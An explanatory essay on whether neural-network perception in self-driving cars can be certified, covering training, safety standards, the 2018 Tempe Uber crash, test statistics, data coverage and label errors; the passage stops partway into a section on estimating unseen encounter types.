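# Certifying learned perception in self-driving cars when training is incomplete and order-dependent

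## How learned perception works and what certification requires

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver, at least on some roads and in some weather. Its software needs a constantly updated description of the lanes, signs and other road users around it, including their speeds. Nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick a pedestrian out of a camera image, so engineers train neural networks on examples. The car's learned perception system uses these networks to turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets their values.

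In certification, someone accountable declares, based on evidence, that a product meets stated safety requirements. Critics doubt that anyone can soundly declare this about a component that learned its behaviour from a finite set of examples shown in a particular order.

Self-driving cars are already in daily service, though their fleets still number only in the thousands. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 US markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It uses roughly 4,000 cars, according to the news site Semafor, cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles on the Texas register in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought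 driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October, some of them only for testing, and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, according to company quarterly results reported in 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

Each service runs inside an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed the system to drive itself. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the supplier Bosch, uses the definition from the standards body SAE International, which covers environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road and traffic features. Companies change this domain when they have to. In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off all US freeways after several traffic incidents, though it kept testing there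 with trained staff, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

### From sensor data to a list of objects

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of a car doing 45 miles per hour. The car will cover that distance in about three seconds. Its cameras record her as a patch of coloured pixels, which is rich in detail but gives no direct measure of distance. Its lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return, producing a sparse cluster of points in three dimensions. Its radar does something similar with radio waves and is good at measuring speed. Uber's 2018 test cars carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

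Perception software processes these streams in stages. Detection picks out the pixels and points that belong to one object and draws a box around them. Classification labels the box, typically by scoring each possible label and keeping the highest-scoring one. Tracking links the box to earlier boxes around the same object. At ten measurements a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between measurements. The tracker calculates her heading and speed from a series of these shifts.

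The perception system produces what *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls a world model, usually a list of objects. A pedestrian's entry might be "pedestrian, 58 metres ahead, moving left at 1.4 metres per second". Other software predicts where each object will go, and the planner chooses how to steer and brake. In this arrangement the planner uses only the list, not the image, so a person missing from the list does not cause it to slow down.

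Hoss and colleagues sort the possible errors into three kinds. The system can get an object's state wrong, such as its speed. It can get an object's existence wrong, by missing a real object or reporting one that is not there. Or it can get the class wrong and list a pedestrian as a cyclist. How much an error matters depends on what the planner does with it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop for a different sign that also orders a stop. The car stops anyway, so no hazard follows.

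Tesla instead uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. A single network that turns video into driving commands may leave an assessor with no object list to test separately.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts with labelled examples, which are sensor recordings in which people, often with software help, have marked and named each object. The network's weights begin at random values, so its first outputs are useless. For each example, the training procedure computes a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the label. A common loss for classification is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If the correct label is "pedestrian", the loss is 1.61 when the network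 gives it a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

The procedure then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It does this for a small batch of examples at a time:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(w_{\text{old}})$$

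Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $B$ is the batch, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\nabla$ gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. With a million examples in batches of 100, one pass through the data makes 10,000 adjustments. Developers usually make many passes, perhaps fifty, shuffling the examples between them, which brings the total to half a million adjustments. A training run is one complete execution of this process, ending in one set of weights.

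Each adjustment starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the order of the training examples can affect the result, and two runs on identical data can end in somewhat different networks (run-to-run variation). A number called the seed fixes the random choices, including the starting weights and the shuffling.

Abrecht and colleagues point out that ordinary loss functions count every example equally, whereas safety engineering treats risk as exposure multiplied by severity. A missed pedestrian far off on the pavement adds as much to the average loss as a missed child in front of the bumper, unless developers give the second case more weight or train on more examples of it.

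Developers divide the data before training so they can check whether the network has learned anything beyond its training examples. They train on one part, use a second (the validation set) to choose settings and decide when to stop, and hold back a third (the test set) until the end. A good test score is evidence of how the network will perform in situations that resemble the test set. It is only an estimate of performance on the road, because all three parts are samples of driving conditions that nobody can record in full.

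After training, developers normally freeze the network, so its weights no longer change and the same input gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. What a car encounters on the road therefore does not alter how it classifies things later. The company may add the car's recordings to the training data and train again, but that produces a new set of weights, which reaches the fleet as a new release. Popular accounts of cars that "learn as they drive" confuse this retraining with learning in the car itself. The difference matters to a certifier because test results apply only to the weights that were tested.

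### What a certifier traditionally looks for

The main standard for safety-related electronics in cars is ISO 26262. Its method suits software that people write. Engineers list the hazards, grade them by severity, exposure and how easily a driver could regain control, and derive written safety requirements. They refine these until each describes a piece of software small enough to build. They must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it, and must be able to trace all code and tests back to requirements. Reviewers read the code, and testers record how much of it their tests have run.

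A brake controller can be checked against its requirements by reviewing and testing its code. Suppose a requirement states that the controller must switch to a backup sensor if two pedal sensors disagree for 50 milliseconds. A reviewer can find the lines of code that make the switch, and a tester can check the threshold by making the sensors disagree for 49 milliseconds and then for 51.

A pedestrian detector fits ISO 26262 badly, starting with its requirement. "Detect pedestrians" is easy to write, but nobody can refine it into statements about pixels that would cover people wearing a raincoat, standing behind a pram or bending to tie a shoe. Hoss and colleagues report that earlier researchers concluded that perception cannot be fully specified except by defining a training set, whereas the standard is based on the assumption that all functionality has been specified. It follows that perception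 cannot be fully verified either, and that tests of it are in general incomplete.

Code review is also much less useful for a neural network, whose code is short and consists mostly of multiplications and additions. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic is right without learning how the network handles raincoats, because that behaviour depends on the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a single image runs nearly all of it.

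A weaker form of testing is still possible. A company can set a requirement on results, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians within 50 metres, and measure the network against it. It can also review the data and the training code. ISO 26262 still applies fully to the ordinary software and electronics around the network, which make up a large part of a real car's systems. The gap in the standard is therefore only partial, but it affects the function that determines whether the car detects a person.

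A second mismatch is that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a program that departs from its specification, but a network can overlook a pedestrian even when every component works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". As Abrecht and colleagues present its reasoning, a condition on the road triggers a latent weakness in the network, which then gives a wrong output that may or may not lead the car to behave dangerously.

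### Who certifies

"Certified" can mean several things. One is government type approval, which a manufacturer must obtain from an authority before it may sell the model. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping on motorways works this way. Hoss and colleagues write that the manufacturer must demonstrate compliance to a "technical service", an expert body that selects and varies the details of the test scenarios itself. One scenario puts small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edge of the area the sensors must cover. A wider UN regulation for fully automated driving, adopted in 2026, should take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald.

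The United States relies on self-certification. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and sells it without prior approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can intervene later if it finds a defect. The declaration covers only what the standards cover, and when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the rules in 2019, there was no federal standard for automated driving systems. Developers could voluntarily send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, which the agency did not approve or reject.

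In a third-party assessment, a company hires an independent organisation to examine its product against a published standard. This can be the most thorough of the three, but it does not by itself give legal permission to sell or drive anything. Companies often need separate, local permission to operate. In Guangzhou, for example, approval of a robotaxi model for trial service covers one area and a set number of cars, according to Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện* (2026).

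### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The conditions were within the limits Uber had set for its tests, which allowed driving at night but only on mapped routes other than highways, at no more than 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or snow.

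The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, and followed her until the end. It never once labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
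| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Besides mislabeling the pedestrian, the software discarded her tracking history whenever it changed her label. It then treated her as a new object, with no past positions from which to work out her direction. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing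 mid-block.

Uber's braking design, more than recognition, shaped what happened next. The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference. When the British testing organisation Thatcham Research restaged the crash with a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

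The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

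The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so nothing had malfunctioned as ISO 26262 uses the term. That makes Tempe a clear example of what the companion standard covers. Yet the rule that erased the tracking history was an ordinary design decision, and reviewers could have examined it by asking what would happen if an object's label kept changing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when the label changed and allowed for people crossing mid-block, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

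## The argument that incomplete, order-dependent training defeats certification

Engineers wrote the rule that erased the Tempe pedestrian's tracking history, but the network had learned to assign labels through training rather than by a written rule, and it labelled her a vehicle and then a bicycle. The argument against certifying learned perception concerns this sort of behaviour and runs roughly as follows.

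1. Developers train a perception network on a finite set of examples, which leaves out situations the car will meet.
2. The resulting weights depend on which examples the developers used and in what order.
3. Nobody can fully specify correct perception, or work out from the weights how the network will behave, so the evidence for safety has to come from tests.
4. Tests cannot cover every input.
5. Passing a test is weak evidence about nearby inputs that nobody tested.
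6. Evidence about one trained network does not carry over to a retrained one.
7. A certifier needs sound evidence, for every release, that the car is acceptably safe throughout its operational design domain.

Therefore nobody can soundly certify a car that relies on learned perception.

The three claims about tests are separate, and some withstand objections much better than others. People often treat them as one, as if the huge number of possible images proved all three.

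Several authors have supplied parts of the argument. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) treated the training data as the network's de facto requirements and asked how anyone could know that the data were complete. A network might behave unexpectedly in a moderately rare case that the data left out. They saw this as a weakness of inductive learning, which draws general rules from examples, because seeing only white swans over thousands of miles does not rule out a black one.

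Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expanded on this in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. If engineers train a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it, the network might learn to recognise either arms and legs or the colour orange. Matthieu Roy, a software dependability engineer at France's National Center for Scientific Research, told the magazine that nobody would put such an algorithm in a plane "because then you cannot prove the system is correct".

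Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, engineers at the Japanese car-parts supplier DENSO, raised the worry about retraining in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018). They invoked the principle "change anything, change everything". Training adjusts all the weights together, so a small change to the data can alter the network's behaviour somewhere unrelated. A later version of their work, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), concluded that learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) also named poor robustness and generalisation as key weaknesses of camera-based perception, though it relied on its authors' judgement rather than accident data.

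Roy's remark comes closest to the full conclusion that incomplete, order-dependent training defeats certification. Koopman and Wagner instead recommended ordinary software that monitors the network and shuts it down when its output is unsafe. In IEEE Spectrum, Koopman asked carmakers to explain to an independent agency why they believe their systems are safe, which would be pointless if no explanation could be good enough.

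### Why nobody can test every input

A one-megapixel colour image consists of a million pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. At 8 bits per value, each of these three million numbers can take 256 levels, so the number of possible images is

$$256^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{7{,}200{,}000}$$

That number has 7.2 million digits, and it covers a single moment from a single camera. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts the output of one camera at 20 to 40 megabytes per second and of one lidar at 10 to 70. Even at the lower camera rate, one second of data can take about $10^{48{,}000{,}000}$ different values.

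Nearly all of these images would look like static, and no camera pointed at a street will ever record them. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a conservative lower bound of $10^{400}$ for the number of 1,200 by 1,200 pixel images that a camera could capture. That is still far too many to test. A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{36}$.

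Tests cannot cover every input, but the same is true of almost any software. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) about a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. He calculated that trying all $2^{54}$ pairs would take more than 10,000 years. A chip that performs a billion multiplications per second would now finish in about seven months. But today's processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying all of those pairs at the same speed would take some $10^{22}$ years. Regulators allow cars with such processors on the road. If untested inputs ruled out certification, they would also rule it out for the brake controller.

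Dijkstra's solution in *On the reliability of programs* was to study the mechanism's internal structure, rather than treat it as a black box, until one is convinced that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. A multiplier repeats a few small circuits many times, so an engineer can check those circuits and the connections between them. A reviewer who has read the brake controller's code knows that it contains a single threshold, so one test on each side of it can represent all the untested durations.

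A perception network has structure too, but that structure does not let a reviewer infer from how the network handles one raincoat how it will handle the next. Stricter measures of code coverage do not help either. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) considers a measure that requires testers to exercise the conditions behind a program's if-then branches. The result depends on the formula inside each neuron, the small unit of calculation from which networks are built. One common formula has no branches, so a single test achieves full coverage. Another puts a branch in every neuron, so the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron and reaches about $10^{90}$ at three hundred neurons.

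Test statistics alone cannot fill this gap at the highest levels of reliability, even for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that classical statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing. Confidence in such software therefore has to rest partly on its structure and on how its developers built it. Because ordinary software has the same problem, the number of possible inputs is not in itself an objection to learned perception, but the certifier still needs some other reason to trust the network on untested inputs.

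### From tested inputs to untested ones

Similar inputs can produce different outputs. IEEE Spectrum describes research from 2013 in which pixel changes invisible to the naked eye stopped an algorithm from recognising a school bus. Koopman and Wagner concluded that a network may not respond the same way to inputs that people consider "almost the same". But researchers had to search for those pixel changes, and ordinary driving may never produce them.

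Rain, glare and blur are more realistic tests. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) added such effects to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street. One system they tested was a network that steers directly from camera images, trained on 292,000 images paired with steering commands. Some effects that barely changed its average error on recorded images still caused unstable steering and failures on the road, where each steering error also changes what the camera records next. Further training on altered images made the network more robust to rain and glare without harming its normal driving. Because this was a fairly small steering network rather than a pedestrian detector, the result is better evidence that offline tests can miss failures than of how often commercial perception fails.

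The best reply to this evidence is that a certifier doesn't need to know how the network will handle each untested image. An acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance that a developer must show before release, can be a failure rate, and statisticians estimate rates from samples. Suppose a certifier draws $n$ encounters at random from all those the car will have, where an encounter is one continuous meeting with a road user or hazard. If the true failure rate is $p$ and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

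$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system handles 3,000 random encounters without a failure, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation does not depend on the number of possible images or on similar images getting similar outputs. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) takes this approach, using statistics on a sample that spans the conditions of use because the input space is too large to test completely.

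This largely answers the argument from untested inputs, but only if the sample is large enough and random. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target for road vehicles of at most one failure in 100 million driving hours. By the formula above, showing this directly would take about 300 million hours without a failure, so the required test mileage is itself a serious problem.

Randomness is harder to arrange than it sounds. As Goldman and Tsotsos point out, developers usually fill a test set by quota, choosing categories of image and then collecting whatever examples they can find for each. They express the expected squared error of the measured accuracy as

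$$\text{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \cdot \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\sigma^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the test set, $N$ is the number in the whole population, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image. The crucial term, $\rho$, is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network succeeds on it. A random draw makes $\rho$ so small that the population size almost cancels out, but collecting images that happen to be easy leaves $\rho$ too large for that. In their example, a correlation of 0.1 makes a test set containing half of all possible images no more informative than 100 images drawn at random.

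Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that larger test sets will not help and that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation, but their formula supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. It shows that nobody can calculate the bias from the test set alone, and that in the worst case the bias is large enough to make the result useless. Their example uses a correlation of 0.1, which a bound they quote rules out when the test set is a tiny fraction of an enormous population, so it does not describe real test sets. They also cite direct evidence of a problem from experiments in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the same process as the originals.

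They also make an exception for all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year, which can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. A robotaxi company could similarly draw encounters at random from everything its cars record in one city. The results might not hold in another city or after a change in the weather, but that matters less if the cars have a restricted operational design domain. If the network did much worse on these random recordings than on the company's chosen test set, the difference would measure the bias.

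Companies do not appear to have settled how much coverage is enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. The experts could describe ways to collect more scenarios, but none reported an established method for deciding when they had enough. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine experts through existing contacts, but at least one of the nine would probably have known of a well-known method if it existed.

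### Why a driving test is not enough

Human drivers seem to be a counterexample to this argument. Governments license people after a short test, even though no examiner can inspect a learner's brain or try every road situation. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues explored this comparison in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* (2020) and concluded that examiners could not simply give a car the same test.

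They estimate that people need only around 30 hours of driver training, but arrive at the exam with 16 to 21 years of experience of moving around in the world, including 10 to 15 years in traffic on foot or on a bicycle. People can also generalise from a few cases. An examiner who watches a candidate stop for one child can reasonably assume that the candidate would also recognise a child in a raincoat, because almost everyone can, but cannot assume the same of a network that stops for the first child. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) identifies the missing part of the exam as maturity of judgement, which the minimum driving age helps to establish for people.

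A test can still keep bad systems off the road, even if it cannot prevent all crashes. Henry Liu, who proposed a national driving test for autonomous vehicles, made both points to Fortune (2024). Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. But a short exam could build more public trust than its evidence of safety justifies.

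The comparison does show that society accepts drivers without proving that they will drive correctly or examining how their brains work. An examiner must test each person separately, but the results for one software release apply to every car that runs it under the same conditions. A company can therefore justify testing a release for thousands of hours, much longer than a driving exam. However, all those cars share the same blind spots.

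### One frozen network or the whole training procedure

The behaviour of a frozen network depends only on its weights, however training produced them, so order-dependent training is not in itself a reason to distrust the network. If two runs with different data orders happened to produce identical weights, the two networks would be equally safe. Utesch and colleagues point out that such a network can still seem erratic, because scenes that look the same to a person can differ enough in the sensor data to produce different reactions. Koopman and Wagner's warning about unrepeatable tests concerned algorithms that make random choices while running, such as some route planners, rather than frozen networks.

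A certifier can therefore examine one network without knowing what other training runs would have produced. Cheng and colleagues did this with networks that suggested manoeuvres for a car on a motorway, based on 84 numbers describing the car, nearby vehicles and the road. The networks were required never to suggest moving sharply left when another vehicle was on the car's left. The researchers translated the networks into mathematical constraints and calculated the highest leftward speed each could suggest in that situation. For five networks of different sizes trained on the same data, this maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. The calculation ran out of time for a sixth, larger network, but they could still prove that it would never suggest more than 3 metres per second.

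Not all the networks met the safety requirement, even though they learned from the same data. The method could show which ones did, but a result for one network did not guarantee the same result for another. The networks differed in size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of data order. Each network also took only 84 numbers as input, compared with the millions in a camera image.

Training history matters again when a developer offers the training procedure as evidence. Cheng and colleagues note that conventional certification relies heavily on rigorous engineering processes. But following a training procedure carefully is weak evidence about the network in the car if the same procedure sometimes produces a good network and sometimes a bad one.

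A certifier should also ask how many networks the developer trained before choosing one. If ten networks each have a true miss rate of 1 percent and are tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians, each will miss ten on average. But if their errors are independent, the network with the best score will probably miss only about five, by chance. Reporting that score would make the network look about twice as good as it is. Testing the chosen network on fresh data removes this bias.

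The objection that the certified network is frozen no longer applies once the company retrains it. Utesch and colleagues warn that an update can remove abilities a system already had. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend recording the training data, settings, starting weights and seeds so that others can reproduce the training. An auditor could use these records to check where the certified network came from, but they would not make the retrained network behave the same way.

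A certifier can reuse more old evidence when networks trained by the same procedure differ less. Developers can measure the differences by repeating the training with only the seed or the data order changed, then comparing the networks on the same encounters. If all the networks stay well within the acceptance criterion and fail in similar situations, earlier results are a reasonable starting point for judging the next release. If some miss pedestrians that others detect, the certifier needs fresh evidence about the network that will go into the cars.

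## Judging whether the training data cover enough

Every training set omits some situations that the car will meet. An assessor therefore learns more by asking how often the car will meet them and how likely the network is to fail in them than by asking whether the data are complete. The assessor can't judge either from the size of the data set, because even a million frames, if all were recorded on dry afternoons, give no evidence of how the network performs in sleet.

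### From operating conditions to a checklist

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in one city, day and night, in any weather except snow. The assessor first breaks this operational design domain into factors, such as lighting, rain, road layout and type of road user, and gives each factor a few values. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) calls the result a data set specification. Each recording has a label for every factor, so anyone can count how many show, say, a cyclist in the rain.

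Kuwajima and colleagues would also fix each condition's share of the test data. In their example, fine days make up 40 percent, fine nights 30, rainy days 20 and rainy nights 10. Each condition has its own performance target. In fine weather, the network must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians by day and 85 percent at night. The researchers also mention a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision, which an assessor could use to find factors missing from the list.

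No such list can be detailed enough to cover textures and pixels, so Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many different real situations, where details nobody specified get into the data by chance. Test tracks and simulators are worse for this because people have to add the details themselves.

The checklist may also lack whole categories. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures from de Gelder and colleagues: how much of the operational design domain the recordings cover, and how much of the recordings the list of scenarios covers. If 3 percent of recorded encounters fit no scenario on the list, the list is incomplete, even if every scenario on it has plenty of examples.

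### Counting combinations

Twelve factors with five values each give $5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$ combinations, far too many to collect. Software testers have the same problem and often settle for covering every pair of values. There are 66 ways to choose two of the twelve factors, and each choice gives 25 pairs of values:

$$\binom{12}{2} \times 5^2 = 66 \times 25 = 1{,}650$$

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) applies this to driving data by dividing the number of pairs that appear in the data set by the number of possible pairs. Each encounter covers 66 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen encounters can cover all 1,650.

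Full pairwise coverage shows only that each pair of listed values appears at least once in the data. A few dozen encounters would be enough to score 100 percent, but a detector trained on so few would be useless. The data could include children at night, children in the rain and rainy nights, but no child on a rainy night. Covering every combination of three values would require finding 27,500 combinations, and covering every combination of four would require 309,375.

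*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90 percent of failures in ordinary software. This figure may not apply to neural networks, because a programmer's mistake often depends on a few conditions in the code, whereas a network combines all its inputs.

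The assessor also needs enough examples of each pair. By the formula $p \approx 3/n$, a network must go through about 300 random encounters in a condition without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians there. If all values were equally common and independent, 7,500 test encounters would supply about 300 for each pair, but real roads are much less even. If 1 percent of encounters happen in heavy rain and, independently, 1 percent involve wheelchair users, a company would need about 3 million encounters to get 300 with both. Counting frames rather than encounters would hide the shortage, because one wheelchair user in view for ten seconds can appear in a hundred frames.

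Comparing the training data with actual driving shows which gaps matter. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures such gaps as the share of combinations in one data set that never occur in another. If cars in service record 1,500 different pairs and 45 are missing from the training data, the figure is 3 percent, and the assessor has 45 gaps to investigate.

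Adding data to fill gaps in coverage changes the proportions of the dataset. For that reason, the aircraft collision avoidance method in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks whether the data reflect the operating conditions before it checks for missing combinations. An assessor should repeat both checks each time data are added.

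### Wrong labels and accidental features

These counts rely on labels, which are often wrong or missing. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people judge each object in several public data sets. In KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, they found 63,348 objects, 60 percent more than the 39,597 in the original labels. In Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, they found only 5 percent more.

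The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the dataset's makers had marked "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that people could identify with high confidence, the number of missing labels fell from 22,710 to 961, equal to 2.4 percent of the number of original labels. But an adult in a KITTI image is 40 pixels tall at roughly 30 metres, so the stricter count leaves out people whom a car at 45 miles per hour would reach in two seconds. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) checked pedestrians alone more closely and found 228 missing and 156 inaccurate boxes in 1,497 KITTI images.

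A missing pedestrian label harms both training and testing. During training, the loss falls when the network treats the pedestrian as background. During testing, detecting the pedestrian counts as a false alarm, and missing them doesn't count as an error. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but mostly preserved their ranking. Researchers can therefore still largely rely on the ranking to choose between detectors, but a certifier has to compare the score itself with a fixed acceptance criterion. Software for finding label errors also performed poorly on these real errors despite performing well on artificial ones, so an assessor should have people relabel a random sample.

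A network can learn the wrong features even from correctly labeled data, as in Koopman's example of the orange safety shirts. An assessor can look for such accidental features by counting how often each feature occurs with each label. If nearly all the road workers in the data wear orange and hardly anyone else does, the network can identify most of them by color alone and may not learn what else distinguishes them.

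Researchers can then edit the images to see whether the network relies on the feature. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) removed objects from pictures and found that networks became worse at marking out the road when there were no cars on it. *ContextShift* (2026) changes an object's surroundings but not the object itself, and separates cases where the detector never proposes the object from cases where it proposes it with less confidence. Developers might recover some of the less confident detections by lowering the confidence threshold, but not the objects the detector never proposed.

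Context such as a kerb and a pram can help a network recognise a half-hidden parent, but a network that relies on context may fail to detect people when the usual cues are missing. These experiments can reveal this problem only for features that someone thought to change.

### Rare events and the heavy tail

Some situations are too rare to collect in useful numbers, however good the checklist. Each may be negligible alone, but together they may matter. If 100,000 types of encounter each occur once in 10 million encounters, they make up 1 percent of all encounters, and training on one type removes only a hundred-thousandth of the problem. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare cases together make up a substantial share of the total probability. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), finding enough unknown hazards in such a distribution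 may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events matters more than the shape of the tail. Suppose an event makes up one in a million training examples. With batches of 100, only about one batch in 10,000 contains it, so the network has few chances to learn from it. Liu and Feng express this through the variance of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights:

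$$\sigma^2_{\text{all examples}} \ge 10^{r} \cdot \sigma^2_{\text{rare examples only}}, \qquad r = -\log_{10} P(\text{rare event})$$

For a one-in-a-million event, $r$ is 6, so the estimate is at least a million times noisier than one that leaves out the contribution of ordinary examples. Imbalances in safety-critical perception reportedly often exceed a million to one, while existing remedies usually work only for imbalances below a thousand to one.

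Liu and Feng's proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing, on average, to the gradient. This assumption fits their own example, a program that learns to stage dangerous traffic situations for tests, but it fits pedestrian detection less well, because a network learns much of what it needs to recognise unusual pedestrians from ordinary ones. The shape of the tail also matters more to an assessor than their argument implies, since it determines how quickly further driving will reveal cases missing from the training data.

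### Estimating what nobody has seen

An assessor can estimate how often a car will have new types of encounter without knowing what those types are. The method uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose a company sorts $n$ encounters into types and finds $f_1$ types with a single example each. Now take one encounter out at random. Its type is absent from the remaining encounters only if it was one of those single examples, which has a probability of $f_1/n$. The next encounter on the road stands in almost the same relation to the whole collection, so its chance of being a new type is also about $f_1/n$. More formally, if type $x$ has probability $p_x$,

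$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^{n-1} \approx \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^{n}$$

The sum on the right is the expected probability of all the types that did not occur in the first $n$ encounters.

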